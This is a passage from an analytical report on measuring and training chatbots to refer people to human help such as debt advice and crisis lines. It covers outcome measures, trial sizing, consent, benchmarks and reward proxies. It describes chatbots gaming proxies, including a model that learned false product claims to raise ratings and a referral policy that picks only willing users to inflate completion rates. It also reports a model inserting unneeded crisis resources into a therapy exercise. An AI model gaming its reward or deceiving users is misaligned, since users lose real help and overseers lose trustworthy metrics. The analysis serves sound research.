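Better referrals can also free up some staff time. Assessments of Limbic users took 41.6 minutes on average, compared with 54.4 minutes for other patients. If the chatbot caused all of that difference, the same staff could carry out about 30% more assessments. This might be one reason waiting times did not rise significantly at the services in the larger Limbic study. But faster assessments do not increase the number of therapists, and patients who came through the chatbot still waited an average of 75.6 days for their first treatment session.

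Money can add capacity more directly. Google has promised $30 million over three years to help crisis hotlines around the world, according to Bell and Richardson. A developer that sends many people to a small debt charity could similarly pay for another adviser.

Before referring anyone, the developer should ask the service how many people it can take each week, which areas and problems it covers, and when it is open. The service also needs a way to pause referrals when it is full. The chatbot could then offer the tenant another service, or tell him that the wait is six weeks and help him write to his landlord in the meantime.

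They should also agree on a return message, which the tenant would have to consent to. It could be as short as "spoke to an adviser", "not eligible" or "could not reach him". Without it, his form might sit in an inbox that nobody reads while he waits for a call. If the message was "could not reach him", the chatbot could check his number with him and offer a call at a time when he can answer.

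## Measuring whether the person arrived

When the debt advice line sends a return message, the developer learns what happened to one tenant. To learn whether a new kind of referral gets more people to a human, the developer needs the same information about thousands of users, including those who never contacted anyone. The developer should decide what to count before seeing any results, because it is easy to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

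### Choosing the outcome and the period

A reasonable main outcome for the debt line is first contact within seven days, as a share of the people who needed an adviser.

Whether someone needed an adviser should be judged from what they wrote, not from how the chatbot replied. Otherwise, a new version that refers more people could look worse than the old one even if it gets more people to the line. Trained reviewers could read a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and mark the users who needed an adviser. They should stop reading where the two versions start to reply differently, so that each version's rate is calculated over the same kind of people.

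Seven days gives the tenant time to ring when the line opens, try again if nobody answers and wait for a callback. Other services need shorter or longer periods, since someone with chest pain should reach help within minutes or hours, while a first appointment with a therapist can take months. A longer period includes more of the people who act late, but also more people who would have made contact anyway. Reporting the rate after one day, seven days and 30 days would show whether a new version brings in more people or only the same people sooner.

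Each person should count once, however many times they call. New and returning clients should have separate rates, as in the crisis line research. Failed attempts should be counted separately from users who never called, because a developer can do something about users who don't call, but only the service can fix a line that nobody answers.

### Six ways to observe it

| Method | What it records | Cost | Likely bias | Privacy risk |
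|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Taps on a link or button | Very low | Includes people who open the page and leave; misses people who act later | Low if the developer keeps only totals |
| Calls started | Taps that open the phone's dialler | Low | Includes calls that nobody answers; misses calls from another phone | Moderate, since a log could show who tried to ring a crisis line |
| Unique number or code | Contacts through a number, link or code that only the chatbot gives out | Moderate | Misses people who use the main number or forget the code | Low for a code that thousands share, high for a personal one |
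| Question asked by the service | People who tell the service that a chatbot suggested it | Moderate, mostly staff time | People forget or prefer not to mention it, and staff skip the question on hard calls | Low if the service passes on only totals |
| Follow-up message | The user's own account | Low | Many people do not answer, and some who do will exaggerate | Moderate or high, since someone else may see the message |
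| Consented record linkage | The service's record of the contact, matched to the user | High | Leaves out people who refuse, and contacts with other services | High, since somebody has to handle identifying data from both sides |

Clicks are the easiest measure to collect, but click data can still be incomplete. Van der Burgt's Dutch helpline trial used a click as its main outcome and had no result for 390 of the 1,222 people randomised (32%), many of whom had closed the page early. Those people did not click, but some could have rung the helpline from memory.

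Clicks don't show whether a person reached help, but a developer can roughly estimate how many did by following up with a small group of users who clicked. If 60 of 200 consenting users reached an adviser, 1,000 clicks would mean roughly 300 first contacts. The developer would have to measure this ratio again after every design change because, for example, a large one-tap button attracts more casual taps than a phone number in plain text.

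A dedicated phone number measures the outcome more directly, because the service's phone system can count the calls an adviser answered. The number has to keep working after the study ends, since a user may find it in an old chat a year later. A dedicated number suits a debt line better than a national crisis line, where people may already know the usual number and a failed transfer could be dangerous. For a crisis service, a tagged link to its web chat is safer.

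Asking callers how they heard of the service is useful for tracking a trend but poor for comparing two versions of a chatbot, because callers do not know which version they used. On a crisis call, the service can ask at the end of the conversation or in a survey afterwards.

A follow-up message needs more precise wording than Koko's question about whether people had "tried" a service. It could ask the tenant whether he has spoken or exchanged messages with a person at the debt advice line. He could choose from "yes", "I tried but could not get through", "I used a different service", "not yet" and "I would rather not say". Text-based services can also study what their users do later. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) did this with young users of krisenchat, a German counselling service staffed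 by humans.

Record linkage produced the most reliable rates for the Veterans Crisis Line and NHS 111, but both had health records to link to. For a chatbot, an independent research group could match the developer's list of consenting users with the service's list of clients, delete the names and report only totals. This would prevent the developer from learning who had asked for debt advice and the service from learning what anyone had told the chatbot. People who agree to this are probably more comfortable with services than those who refuse, so the measured rate is likely to be higher than the rate for users in general.

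### Why anonymous helplines can report only totals

To match a caller with a chatbot user, the helpline and the chatbot's developer must both hold the same identifier for that person, such as a phone number, an email address or a personal code. Anonymous helplines avoid keeping such information, and the Dutch researchers did not even collect IP addresses, which identify an internet connection. An anonymous helpline can still report on groups. Suppose the developer randomly assigns 20,000 users to two versions of the referral, 10,000 to each, and each version has its own web chat link. The helpline counts the conversations in which a counsellor replied, and finds 90 from the first link and 140 from the second. The developer can then calculate rates of 0.9% and 1.4% without either organisation knowing who made contact. These are not quite rates per person, because someone who comes back three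 times would count as three conversations. The groups also have to be large, because a total from a link that only five people received could reveal who made contact.

### Closed-loop referral

Health services call a referral "closed-loop" when its result gets back to the referrer. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Closing the Loop* (2017) sets out how this should work when a US family doctor refers a patient to a specialist. An expert panel divided the process into nine steps, beginning with the doctor's order, and wanted a named person or team to be responsible for each. The loop closes when the practice has confirmed that the consultation took place and both the doctor and the patient know the outcome and the plan for further care.

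The panel had good reason to worry about whether specialists report back to the referring doctor. In one study it cites, a quarter of family doctors had received nothing from the specialist within four weeks of the visit. Claims data from a group of Harvard-affiliated organisations included 46 malpractice claims over referrals between 2006 and 2015, which cost $11 million.

Much of the panel's advice would also suit a chatbot that refers people to a debt advice line. The chatbot's operator and the advice line should agree on what "completed", "unresolved" and "discontinued" mean, how long a client should expect to wait, and who does what when a referral stalls. If the line normally calls people back within two working days, a referral with no news after three is overdue, and somebody should look for the tenant's form.

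California has turned the idea into a rule for Medi-Cal, its public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) defines a closed-loop referral as one that is "tracked, supported, monitored and results in a Known Closure". Since July 2025, health plans have had to follow this process for two services aimed at the members with the greatest needs. DHCS's *Closed-Loop Referral Implementation Guidance* (2025) lists the permitted reasons for closure:

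- the person received services
- the provider declined the referral
- nobody could reach the person
- the person was no longer eligible
- the person declined or no longer needed the service
- the plan refused authorisation
- some other reason

A plan can therefore close the loop on a referral without the person receiving services. Suppose a plan makes 100 referrals. Forty-five people receive services, 20 decline, and the provider turns away 10 as ineligible and cannot reach the other 25. The plan has closed all 100 loops, but only 45 people got help. The share who spoke to the provider at all could be from 45% to 75%, depending on how many of those who declined or were ineligible had done so. A developer who adopted this system would need to add "spoke to a worker" as a separate status.

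Medi-Cal plans must also keep each person's name, date of birth, phone number, address, gender and race or ethnicity. An insurer already has most of this, but a chatbot company would have to start collecting it. For the tenant, a random reference code, a date and a status would be enough, as long as only the debt line could connect the code to his name. Plans must collect status updates at least once a month, but monthly updates would be too slow for him if he had a court date in two weeks.

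DHCS's *Closed Loop Referral (CLR) FAQ* gave plans a grace period, with compliance reviews starting a year after the rules took effect. There has been little time to learn whether tracking referrals this way gets more people to a service.

### When people do not answer

When nobody can link records, a follow-up question is often the only way to measure whether people sought help. In the Koko trial, 159 of the 325 people in the treatment group who answered said they had tried a crisis service, compared with 130 of 327 in the control group. Another 450 people in the treatment group and 478 in the control group never answered, so the true difference between the groups depends heavily on what they did.

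Overall use would have been 77% if everyone who did not answer had used a service, and 18% if none of them had. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, even before allowing for people who misremembered or exaggerated. This table shows how different assumptions about the users who did not answer change the comparison.

| Assumption about people who did not answer | Treatment group (775 people) | Control group (805 people) | Difference |
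|---|---|---|---|
| None used a service | 20.5% | 16.1% | About 4 points |
| They used services as often as those in their group who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% | About 9 points |
| 23% of the treatment group's silent users did, and 30% of the control group's | 33.9% | 34.0% | None |
| All used a service | 78.6% | 75.5% | About 3 points |

Three of the four assumptions favour the treatment, but the one in the third row is plausible. A gap of seven percentage points between the users who did not answer in the two groups would eliminate the effect. This might happen if people who read the messages but did not seek help were embarrassed to admit it, and so ignored the question.

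A small error in the published paper makes the treatment look slightly less effective in the analysis that counts people who didn't respond as not having used a service. The paper reports a risk ratio of 1.20, meaning that people in the treatment group were 20% more likely to use a service, but its own percentages give 20.5 / 16.1 = 1.27. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts is 1.03 to 1.57, compared with the printed 1.04 to 1.42. With either interval, the effect could be very small.

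Jaroszewski and colleagues compared the people who answered with those who did not. Those who did not answer were somewhat more likely to be at high risk (50.6% compared with 45.8%), but chance could explain the difference. The researchers also filled in the missing answers statistically 1,000 times and got nearly the same result. That method can use only what Koko had recorded about each person, such as their risk level and type of crisis, so it cannot identify people who didn't reply because they were on the phone to a counsellor.

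Counting people who don't answer the follow-up as not having reached a service gives a cautious estimate of the overall rate, but it can make comparisons misleading. Suppose 30% of users reach a service under both versions of a chatbot, but the new version is friendlier and 60% of its users answer the follow-up, compared with 40% for the old one. If the people who answer are typical, the developer would record 18% for the new version and 12% for the old. The new version would appear to get 50% more users to a service, when it had only got more of them to reply.

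A second message through a different channel would reduce the problem. A developer could also have a person try hard to reach 100 silent users from each group, picked at random from those who had agreed to a call. Even 60 answers per group would give a better idea of what the silent users did than any assumption in the table.

### A comparison group of the right size

Some people would have called the debt advice line whatever the chatbot did, so a developer cannot credit a new kind of referral with every contact that follows it. If 200 of 1,000 users reach the line within seven days of the new referral, and 160 of 1,000 similar users do so after the old one, the new design added about 40 contacts.

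Comparing this month with last month is a weak substitute for random assignment, because demand for help can change for other reasons. A rise in energy bills or a television programme about debt can increase calls to a helpline, and in the NHS study of a referral chatbot, referrals also rose by 6% at the services without one. Random assignment avoids this problem because both groups are compared over the same month. One group can get the usual referral and the other the new one, so nobody has to go without help.

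The groups have to be large enough to show a difference of a realistic size. Suppose the usual referral gets 16% of people to a service, the rate for crisis line callers sent to a new mental health provider, and the developer hopes to reach 20%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

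n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,443

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 1,447, so the developer should plan for about 1,450 people in each group. Small changes in the rates can change this number a lot.

| Rate with the usual referral | Rate with the new one | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 30% | 140 |
| 16% | 20% | 1,450 |
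| 16% | 18% | 5,500 |
| 8% | 10% | 3,200 |
| 0.6% | 1.2% | 3,900 |

The fourth row also describes a trial in which the true rates are 16% and 20% but half of the contacts go unrecorded, for example because people ring the main number instead of the special one. Missing half of the contacts more than doubles the number of people the trial needs. If only 41% of people answer a follow-up message, as in the Koko trial, the developer has to enrol about 3,500 in each group to hear from 1,450, and enrolling more people does not remove the bias from people not replying.

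Koko had about 326 answers per group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 11 percentage points or more. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, which is another reason to treat Koko's nine-point difference with caution.

A popular chatbot could recruit 2,900 people with money problems in a day, but a debt charity might take months to receive that many. A charity can still run a useful trial if it tests a big change, such as ringing people back instead of giving them a phone number. If the developer assigns whole regions or weeks instead of individual users, the trial needs more people, because users in the same week face the same queues and news.

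### Consent to an experiment

Koko's second trial, published by Cohen and colleagues, started an argument about whether people in distress had agreed to take part. Koko's software picked out users aged 18 to 25 who had posted any of more than a thousand keywords on social media platforms such as Tumblr, Discord and Telegram, and sent them to a Koko chatbot. The chatbot showed them a privacy policy and terms of service, which mentioned that researchers could use their data, and then asked what they were struggling with. People who appeared to be at risk got either the number of a crisis hotline or a one-minute programme that gave the hotline's details and helped them write a safety plan.

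Among the trial's 374 participants, those who got the programme were more than twice as likely to report using the resources it had given them. The programme also asked people to promise to check their notifications the next day. If the control group wasn't asked to do this, the difference could have affected who answered the follow-up.

The researchers' university did not require informed consent because it decided the project was not research on human subjects, since Koko ran the experiment and university staff analysed only data without names. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, thought it plainly unethical to try an unproven programme on people who might be suicidal. Robert Morris of Koko replied that an extra consent form at that moment would have driven many people away and kept them from getting help.

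The control group got what platforms normally offer and the other group also got the hotline, which weakens Caplan's objection in one respect. But a person in crisis is unlikely to read a privacy policy, and the university's ruling covered only its own part of the work. Nobody independent appears to have reviewed the experiment itself.

The Dutch trial shows that asking people to join a study need not keep them from help. Visitors to the helpline's self-test could choose "No, I just want to fill in the self-test" and go straight there. Those who chose to take part read an information page, gave consent and confirmed that they were at least 16. Even with these steps, the researchers randomised 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts in under three months. A medical ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand. However, the results cover only people who volunteered.

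Koko's first trial had also relied on its terms of service, and a Harvard board had approved the analysis of the anonymous data. In that paper, Jaroszewski and colleagues leave open how much an app should tell people about experiments on what it shows them. A sensible answer would depend on what the developer wants to do. Comparing group totals for two ordinary wordings might need only a public notice and an independent ethics review. Sending follow-up messages or linking records should require each person's agreement. A developer could ask for it in the account settings, long before any crisis, or after the chatbot has given the person the help.

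### What the benchmarks score

Most developers currently measure how the chatbot responds, which is much easier than measuring whether the person reached help. One example is VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, developed mainly by the US mental health company Spring Health. One AI model plays a user in distress, the chatbot replies, and a second model scores the conversation. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) described a first version with ten invented users. One of its five scores covered whether the chatbot took suitable action, such as giving crisis resources. The scoring model's ratings matched clinicians' ratings in only 41% to 60% of conversations, depending on the score, and were usually more lenient. The chatbots already scored close to the maximum.

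The later version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), is considerably better. It has 100 invented users, conversations of up to 30 turns and a separate score called "Guides to Human Care". The scoring model answers mostly yes-or-no questions about specific faults rather than giving an overall impression. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that clinicians' ratings agreed with each other at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and that the scoring model agreed with the clinicians at least as well.

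VERA-MH scores only the text of the replies. It ignores pop-ups and any handover to a human outside the chat, so Gemini's one-touch panel and Claude's helpline banner would not affect the score, even if they led more people to call than the reply itself did. The simulated users can lose patience and leave, but they can't call a helpline. Belli and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one chatbot at around $220 in May 2026, which is less than a researcher would spend on following up a few dozen real people.

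*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is larger and covers self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each on the same 200 simulated cases. The scoring model matched the clinicians' agreed rating on 94.2% of items. Nearly every configuration did well on clinical judgement, with an average score of 99.8 out of 100. The average was 79.9 for exploring risk, which includes asking the questions needed to understand the danger, and the worst configuration scored 22.1.

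K-Bench sometimes did not score the referral. Conversations ended after 20 turns, and when a simulated user disclosed several problems, the chatbot could run out of turns before it made a referral. K-Bench then marked the referral items as not applicable, so a slow chatbot lost no points for never naming a service. The simulated users may also be less realistic than they seem. Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated users' language with that of 50 real conversations, but none of these involved risk, because the original studies had excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well the simulation imitates someone who is suicidal or afraid of a partner.

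Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench did not measure help-seeking, and that measuring it would require studies in real services. Benchmarks are still useful for screening out chatbots that miss a crisis or give dangerous advice before anyone in distress uses them. To test whether a higher score also means more people reach help, a developer could randomly assign users to two acceptable versions with different scores and count how many in each group make first contact with a service. The result could go either way, since in the eating disorder trial, the part of the chatbot that led more people to report using services was not one of the parts they found most helpful.

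### What California will count

A California law, *CA SB243*, will produce the first regular official figures on chatbot referrals. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they "issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. They do not have to report how many people received a notification, clicked on it or reached anyone.

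A count of notifications is hard to interpret without the number of people who received them. Suppose two companies each report 100,000 notifications, but one sent a single notification to each of 100,000 users and the other sent ten to each of 10,000. If the notifications led 2% of each company's recipients to contact a crisis line, that would be 2,000 people for the first company and 200 for the second. In the audit of how chatbots respond to refusals, some chatbots repeated their recommendation ten times and others gave it once, so differences of this size are plausible if each repetition counts as a notification.

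A high number could also mean that a company has many users in distress, or that its software wrongly flags song lyrics. SB 243 requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies with identical users could therefore report very different totals.

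An earlier draft would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought the subject up, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The draft also required regular audits by an outside organisation. A later analysis for the Legislature shows a count of referrals in place of the two reported figures. The number of detections would have been a rough denominator for that count, and a company with 50,000 detections and 5,000 referrals could have been asked to explain the gap.

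The annual reports must leave out personal information about users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, and the state will publish data from them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Under both rules, companies could still report more informative totals, such as how many different users received a notification. If each company had its own tagged link to a crisis line's web chat, the crisis line could also report, without identifying users, how many conversations from that link a counsellor had answered.

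## Training a model on completed handoffs

A developer that can count people's first contacts with a service could use the count to choose between two versions of a chatbot. It could also train the model on the count, so that the model writes more of the replies that get people to a service. Nobody appears to have published an attempt at such training for referrals to human help. However, developers have trained language models on advert clicks and sales, and have run into problems that would also arise with referrals.

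### Why raters reward a phone number

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a reply, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the simplest version uses the same calculation that teaches a model to imitate text, except that each reply counts in proportion to its score. Human scores are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask people which of two replies is better and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the replies.

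Suppose two replies to the tenant are equally kind and clear, but one ends with the debt line's number. A rater who sees only the text will probably choose that one because it looks more complete. The rater can't know that the tenant hates phone calls and will never call the number. After training on thousands of similar choices, the reward model scores replies higher when they include a phone number, and the chatbot learns to include one whenever it can.

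Written marking schemes can have the same effect if developers train on them. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of mental health replies, reserves full marks in some crisis categories for replies that include accurate local crisis lines. The criteria in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) are more careful. They cover whether the chatbot suggests professional or crisis support when appropriate and whether it helps a teenager identify someone to turn to, but they still apply only to the conversation.

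Too much of this training might lead models to suggest crisis lines when doing so is harmful. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models 250 moments from prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient with post-traumatic stress deliberately relives a memory and stays with the distress. Three other models judged the replies and flagged 274 cases of crisis resources inserted into the exercise, 139 of them from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, Gemini interrupted a client's memory of a car crash with breathing advice and a suggestion to contact emergency services or a crisis line if the client could not stay safe.

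Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare any model before and after that training, and Sonnet's low count suggests that the problem is avoidable. The figure of 274 also appears to be a total of judges' ratings, so a single reply could be counted three times. The judges agreed only moderately about when crisis resources were appropriate.

### Three policies, three winners

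An AI could follow one of three policies when replying to 100 people who all need a debt adviser. Policy A gives everyone the phone number. Policy B refers 60 people and connects them directly. Policy C refers only the five who seem most willing.

| Policy | People referred | People who arrive | Completion per referral | Arrivals per person in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: number for everyone | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
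| B: direct connection for 60 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 18% |
| C: only the most willing | 5 | 4 | 80% | 4% |

A grader who counts replies with a referral would pick A. A grader who measures completions per referral would pick C, which leaves 95 people without even a phone number. B gets the most people to an adviser, and only the last column covers everyone who needed one.

A developer could end up with Policy C by accident. Suppose the model earns 1 point for each arrival and loses *c* points for each referral that fails. Referring someone whose chance of arriving is *p* then raises the expected score only if *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above zero, so *p* must be above *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 1, the model should refer only people who are more likely than not to arrive, and C scores 3, B scores −24 and A scores −80. If *c* is 0.2, the threshold falls to about 17%, and B scores highest, with 9.6 points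 against 3.8 for C and −8 for A.

B's 18 arrivals don't measure what happened to the 40 people it did not refer. The count would be the same whether B helped them in some other way or ignored them. They should be at least as well off as under Policy A. Giving them a phone number would take almost no effort and would produce about four more arrivals if they used it at A's average rate. The true number might be lower, since B may have left out the people who were least likely to call.

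What else the chatbot should offer people it did not refer depends on the reason. People who refused should get help with what they asked for and an easy way to change their minds. If the line was full, they need another service or a place in the queue. The hardest case is when the model predicted that someone would not go. Users who write in broken English may have arrived less often in the past because the line had no interpreter, and a model trained on those results would lead the chatbot to refer them less often in future. The developer could check such predictions by connecting a random few of the 40 people and counting how many arrive.

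### Late, rare and missing results

A rater can score a reply in a minute, but the person referred to human help may not call for days. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studied similar delays in a simulated food wholesaler, where customers who receive short deliveries cut their orders weeks later. Of 16 leading models, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. In the quarters where customers reacted this way, models wrote down the link between short deliveries and smaller orders 21% of the time, but they noted it and protected every customer within three days only 4% of the time.

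When Bansal and colleagues trained a smaller model on daily proxy measures of good stock control, its daily scores rose but its 90-day profit fell. A later method, which had the model practise from saved points in earlier runs, cut the share of quarters with severe losses from 25% to 8%, though the gain in profit remained uncertain. That method relied on being able to return to any morning and try a different stock order, but a developer can't go back to Monday and give the tenant a different reply.

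Training is noisy when the result being rewarded is rare. If 1% of conversations lead to a first contact, 1,000 conversations will produce about ten, but chance alone could easily make that five or 16. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model to write adverts at Meta (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), so they rewarded clicks instead of purchases, which were too rare and noisy. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, adverts from those given the trained model had a 6.7% higher click rate, but this does not show that anyone bought more. Meta also had past adverts that differed only in their wording and had each been seen by many people, whereas a chatbot writes most of its replies for one person.

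Developers never learn the results of many handoffs. Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes his company's sales chatbot, Javo, which learned from 4.6 million conversations with customers. Only 17.4% of those conversations had a recorded outcome. If a developer treated missing outcomes as failures, its chatbot would learn to favour the referrals whose outcomes were easiest to record. It might give a tenant a web chat link, for example, when a phone number would suit them better.

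It is also hard to tell which message caused the outcome. Javo's training compared sellers' messages from similar points in different conversations, and ranked those that came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy above those that came before the customer stalled or left. But a message can come before a booking without causing it. Sellers mostly ask "Shall I book you in for Tuesday?" when the customer has already agreed, so a model could learn to ask it of people who are not ready.

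Javo still appears to have changed what people did. In a randomised trial of 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than without a sales chatbot. Visitors who chatted with Javo completed purchases, bookings and other target actions 21.6% more often than those who chatted with GPT-5.2, an older general model, in the same chat window. The vendor ran the study, and people browsing a shop have much less to fear from the next step than people with debts do.

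### When a proxy is good enough

A developer who cannot wait to learn whether people reached human help could train on an outcome that is known sooner, such as taps on a web chat button. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains when a fast outcome can stand in for a slow one. The method combines an experiment that records only the fast outcome with older records that contain both. The surrogate index is the average slow outcome in the older records among people with the same fast outcome and background.

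Suppose 30% of past users who tapped the button reached an adviser, compared with 2% of those who did not. A new version of the chatbot raises the share of users who tap the button from 10% to 20%. The predicted arrival rate then rises from 4.8% (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) to 7.6% (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02), a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

The estimate is valid only under three conditions. First, users of the two versions must not differ in ways that affect the result, except in background characteristics the analysis adjusts for. Random assignment meets this condition. Second, the new version must affect arrivals only through taps. This would be false if a bigger button attracted idle taps or if the reply also made people more willing to phone. Third, taps must predict arrivals equally well in the old records and the new experiment. They might not if the old records came only from people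 who had agreed to follow-up.

Keen users are a further problem because they are more likely both to tap and to arrive. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden common cause, such as keenness, makes the method overestimate the long-term benefit. An extra tap from a hesitant user probably raises the chance of arrival by less than 28 percentage points, so the true gain would be below 2.8 points.

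Proxies can work well when they are close to the real outcome. Athey and colleagues used results from the first six quarters of a Californian job training experiment to estimate its effect on employment over nine years, and their estimate was close to the true effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that conclusions from 14 days of Netflix data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But the shorter tests identified only 65% to 79% of the versions that the longer tests would have approved.

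*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In one exception, Facebook showed people only relevant notifications, and their time on the site fell at first but was higher than the control group's after a year. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the outcome itself. For the debt line, that would mean counting first contacts within a day instead of taps.

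A proxy is more likely to fail when it is used to train a model than when it is used only for measurement. An experiment compares a few chosen versions, while training searches a huge number of possible replies for any that raise the score, including those that get taps without arrivals. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows how much the choice of target can matter. A policy based on predicted 18-month revenue performed well, but one that directly maximised revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing approach. A developer who trains on taps should therefore keep checking arrivals, and stop training if taps rise but arrivals do not.

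### Message tests, old conversations and simulated users

A more cautious developer could test different instructions for the model instead of training it. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAGE* with Ash, the AI emotional support tool. In each of eight rounds, AI agents studied recent conversations and suggested changes to Ash's instructions. After a clinical review, the company tested the new instructions on users for about 48 hours. It rejected any version that did worse on safety or sycophancy checks and kept the remaining version that brought the most users back the next day.

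The measured gains add up to a 29.4% rise in next-day return, but picking the winner of each round tends to favor results inflated by chance. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate the gain at 13.2%. Only two of the eight rounds produced a clear improvement on their own.

They chose next-day return because the app records it automatically, and because people who used Ash more had larger improvements in depression symptoms, though people may also keep using the app because they feel better. For handoffs, next-day return could be a harmful target, because a user who finds a therapist and stops opening the app counts as a loss. Customer service has a similar measure. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) judges a support chatbot partly by the share of conversations it closes without a human. If a debt charity copied that target, its chatbot would be rewarded for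 keeping people away from advisers.

Old conversations are more useful if the chatbot made some of its choices at random. For example, if it offered a callback to a random 20% of users, a developer could give each of those users' conversations five times the weight to estimate what would happen if everyone got the offer. Reweighting can't estimate the effect of an offer that the chatbot never made.

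Simulated users are cheap and can't be harmed, but they are easier to help than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they give more specific information than real customers and complain less harshly, which can make a chatbot look more capable than it is. In *DIAL* (2025), developers trained a chatbot on simulated conversations to reduce its faults, but the faults became more common in a test with real users.

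### Rating advice after its consequences

Simulation may be more useful for showing a rater what could happen next. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see all of a product's features. In the usual method, a simulated shopper rated the chatbot right after the conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose but shoppers made worse purchases, because the chatbot learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution.

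In the alternative, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the shopper rated the chatbot only after buying something and finding out whether it met their needs. Both satisfaction and the quality of purchases improved. The researchers then tested the two trained chatbots with 200 people in an online shopping exercise.

| Result in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
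|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For a referral, the simulation could show the rater that the tenant rang at nine, waited 40 minutes and learned that the service did not cover his area. The rater would then score a reply higher if the chatbot had checked his postcode than if it had ended the reply in a friendlier way.

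Shopping is easier to simulate than a referral, though. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fixed fact, while the outcome of a referral depends on the tenant's courage, the length of the queue and the adviser he gets. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no reason to mislead anyone, as long as its replies cannot influence those errors. Even so, a simulation with unrealistically short queues would teach the chatbot to send people to busy services, so the developer would need real data from the debt line.

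### An algorithm that chose whom to call

An AI system allocates human help on a large scale in India, where the charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, so health workers call some of them. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that the programme had 200,000 mothers enrolled at any one time and enough staff for 1,000 calls a week.

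Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the system that chose whom to call. It counted a mother as engaged in a week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It used past records to estimate how likely each mother was to be engaged the following week with and without a call. It then gave her a priority score called a Whittle index, the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally attractive. Staff called the mothers with the highest scores, up to the number they had time for.

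This method avoids the mistake in Policy C because it favours people for whom a call makes the most difference. Suppose a debt adviser has time for one call. A call would raise a keen user's chance of getting advice from 80% to 85%, and the tenant's from 10% to 35%. The adviser should call the tenant, even though he would still be much less likely than the keen user to get advice.

In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, calling those chosen by the algorithm reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by 5%, which could easily be due to chance. In a later trial with 3,000 mothers in each group, a system trained to make better choices about whom to call reduced the loss by 31%, compared with 10% for one trained only to predict engagement accurately.

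Listening to messages is only a proxy for better health. Health workers interviewed 1,554 women about three months after they were due to give birth. About 31% of those the system had selected and called were still taking calcium, compared with 24% of similar women who got no call. For iron, the figures were 28% and 23%. Verma and colleagues call both differences significant, but chance alone would produce a difference this large for iron about one time in ten. The interviews also covered many other topics, which makes a chance result for calcium more likely. More of the women who got calls could correctly give their baby's birth weight, and the evidence for this is stronger.

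### What a model could learn to do instead

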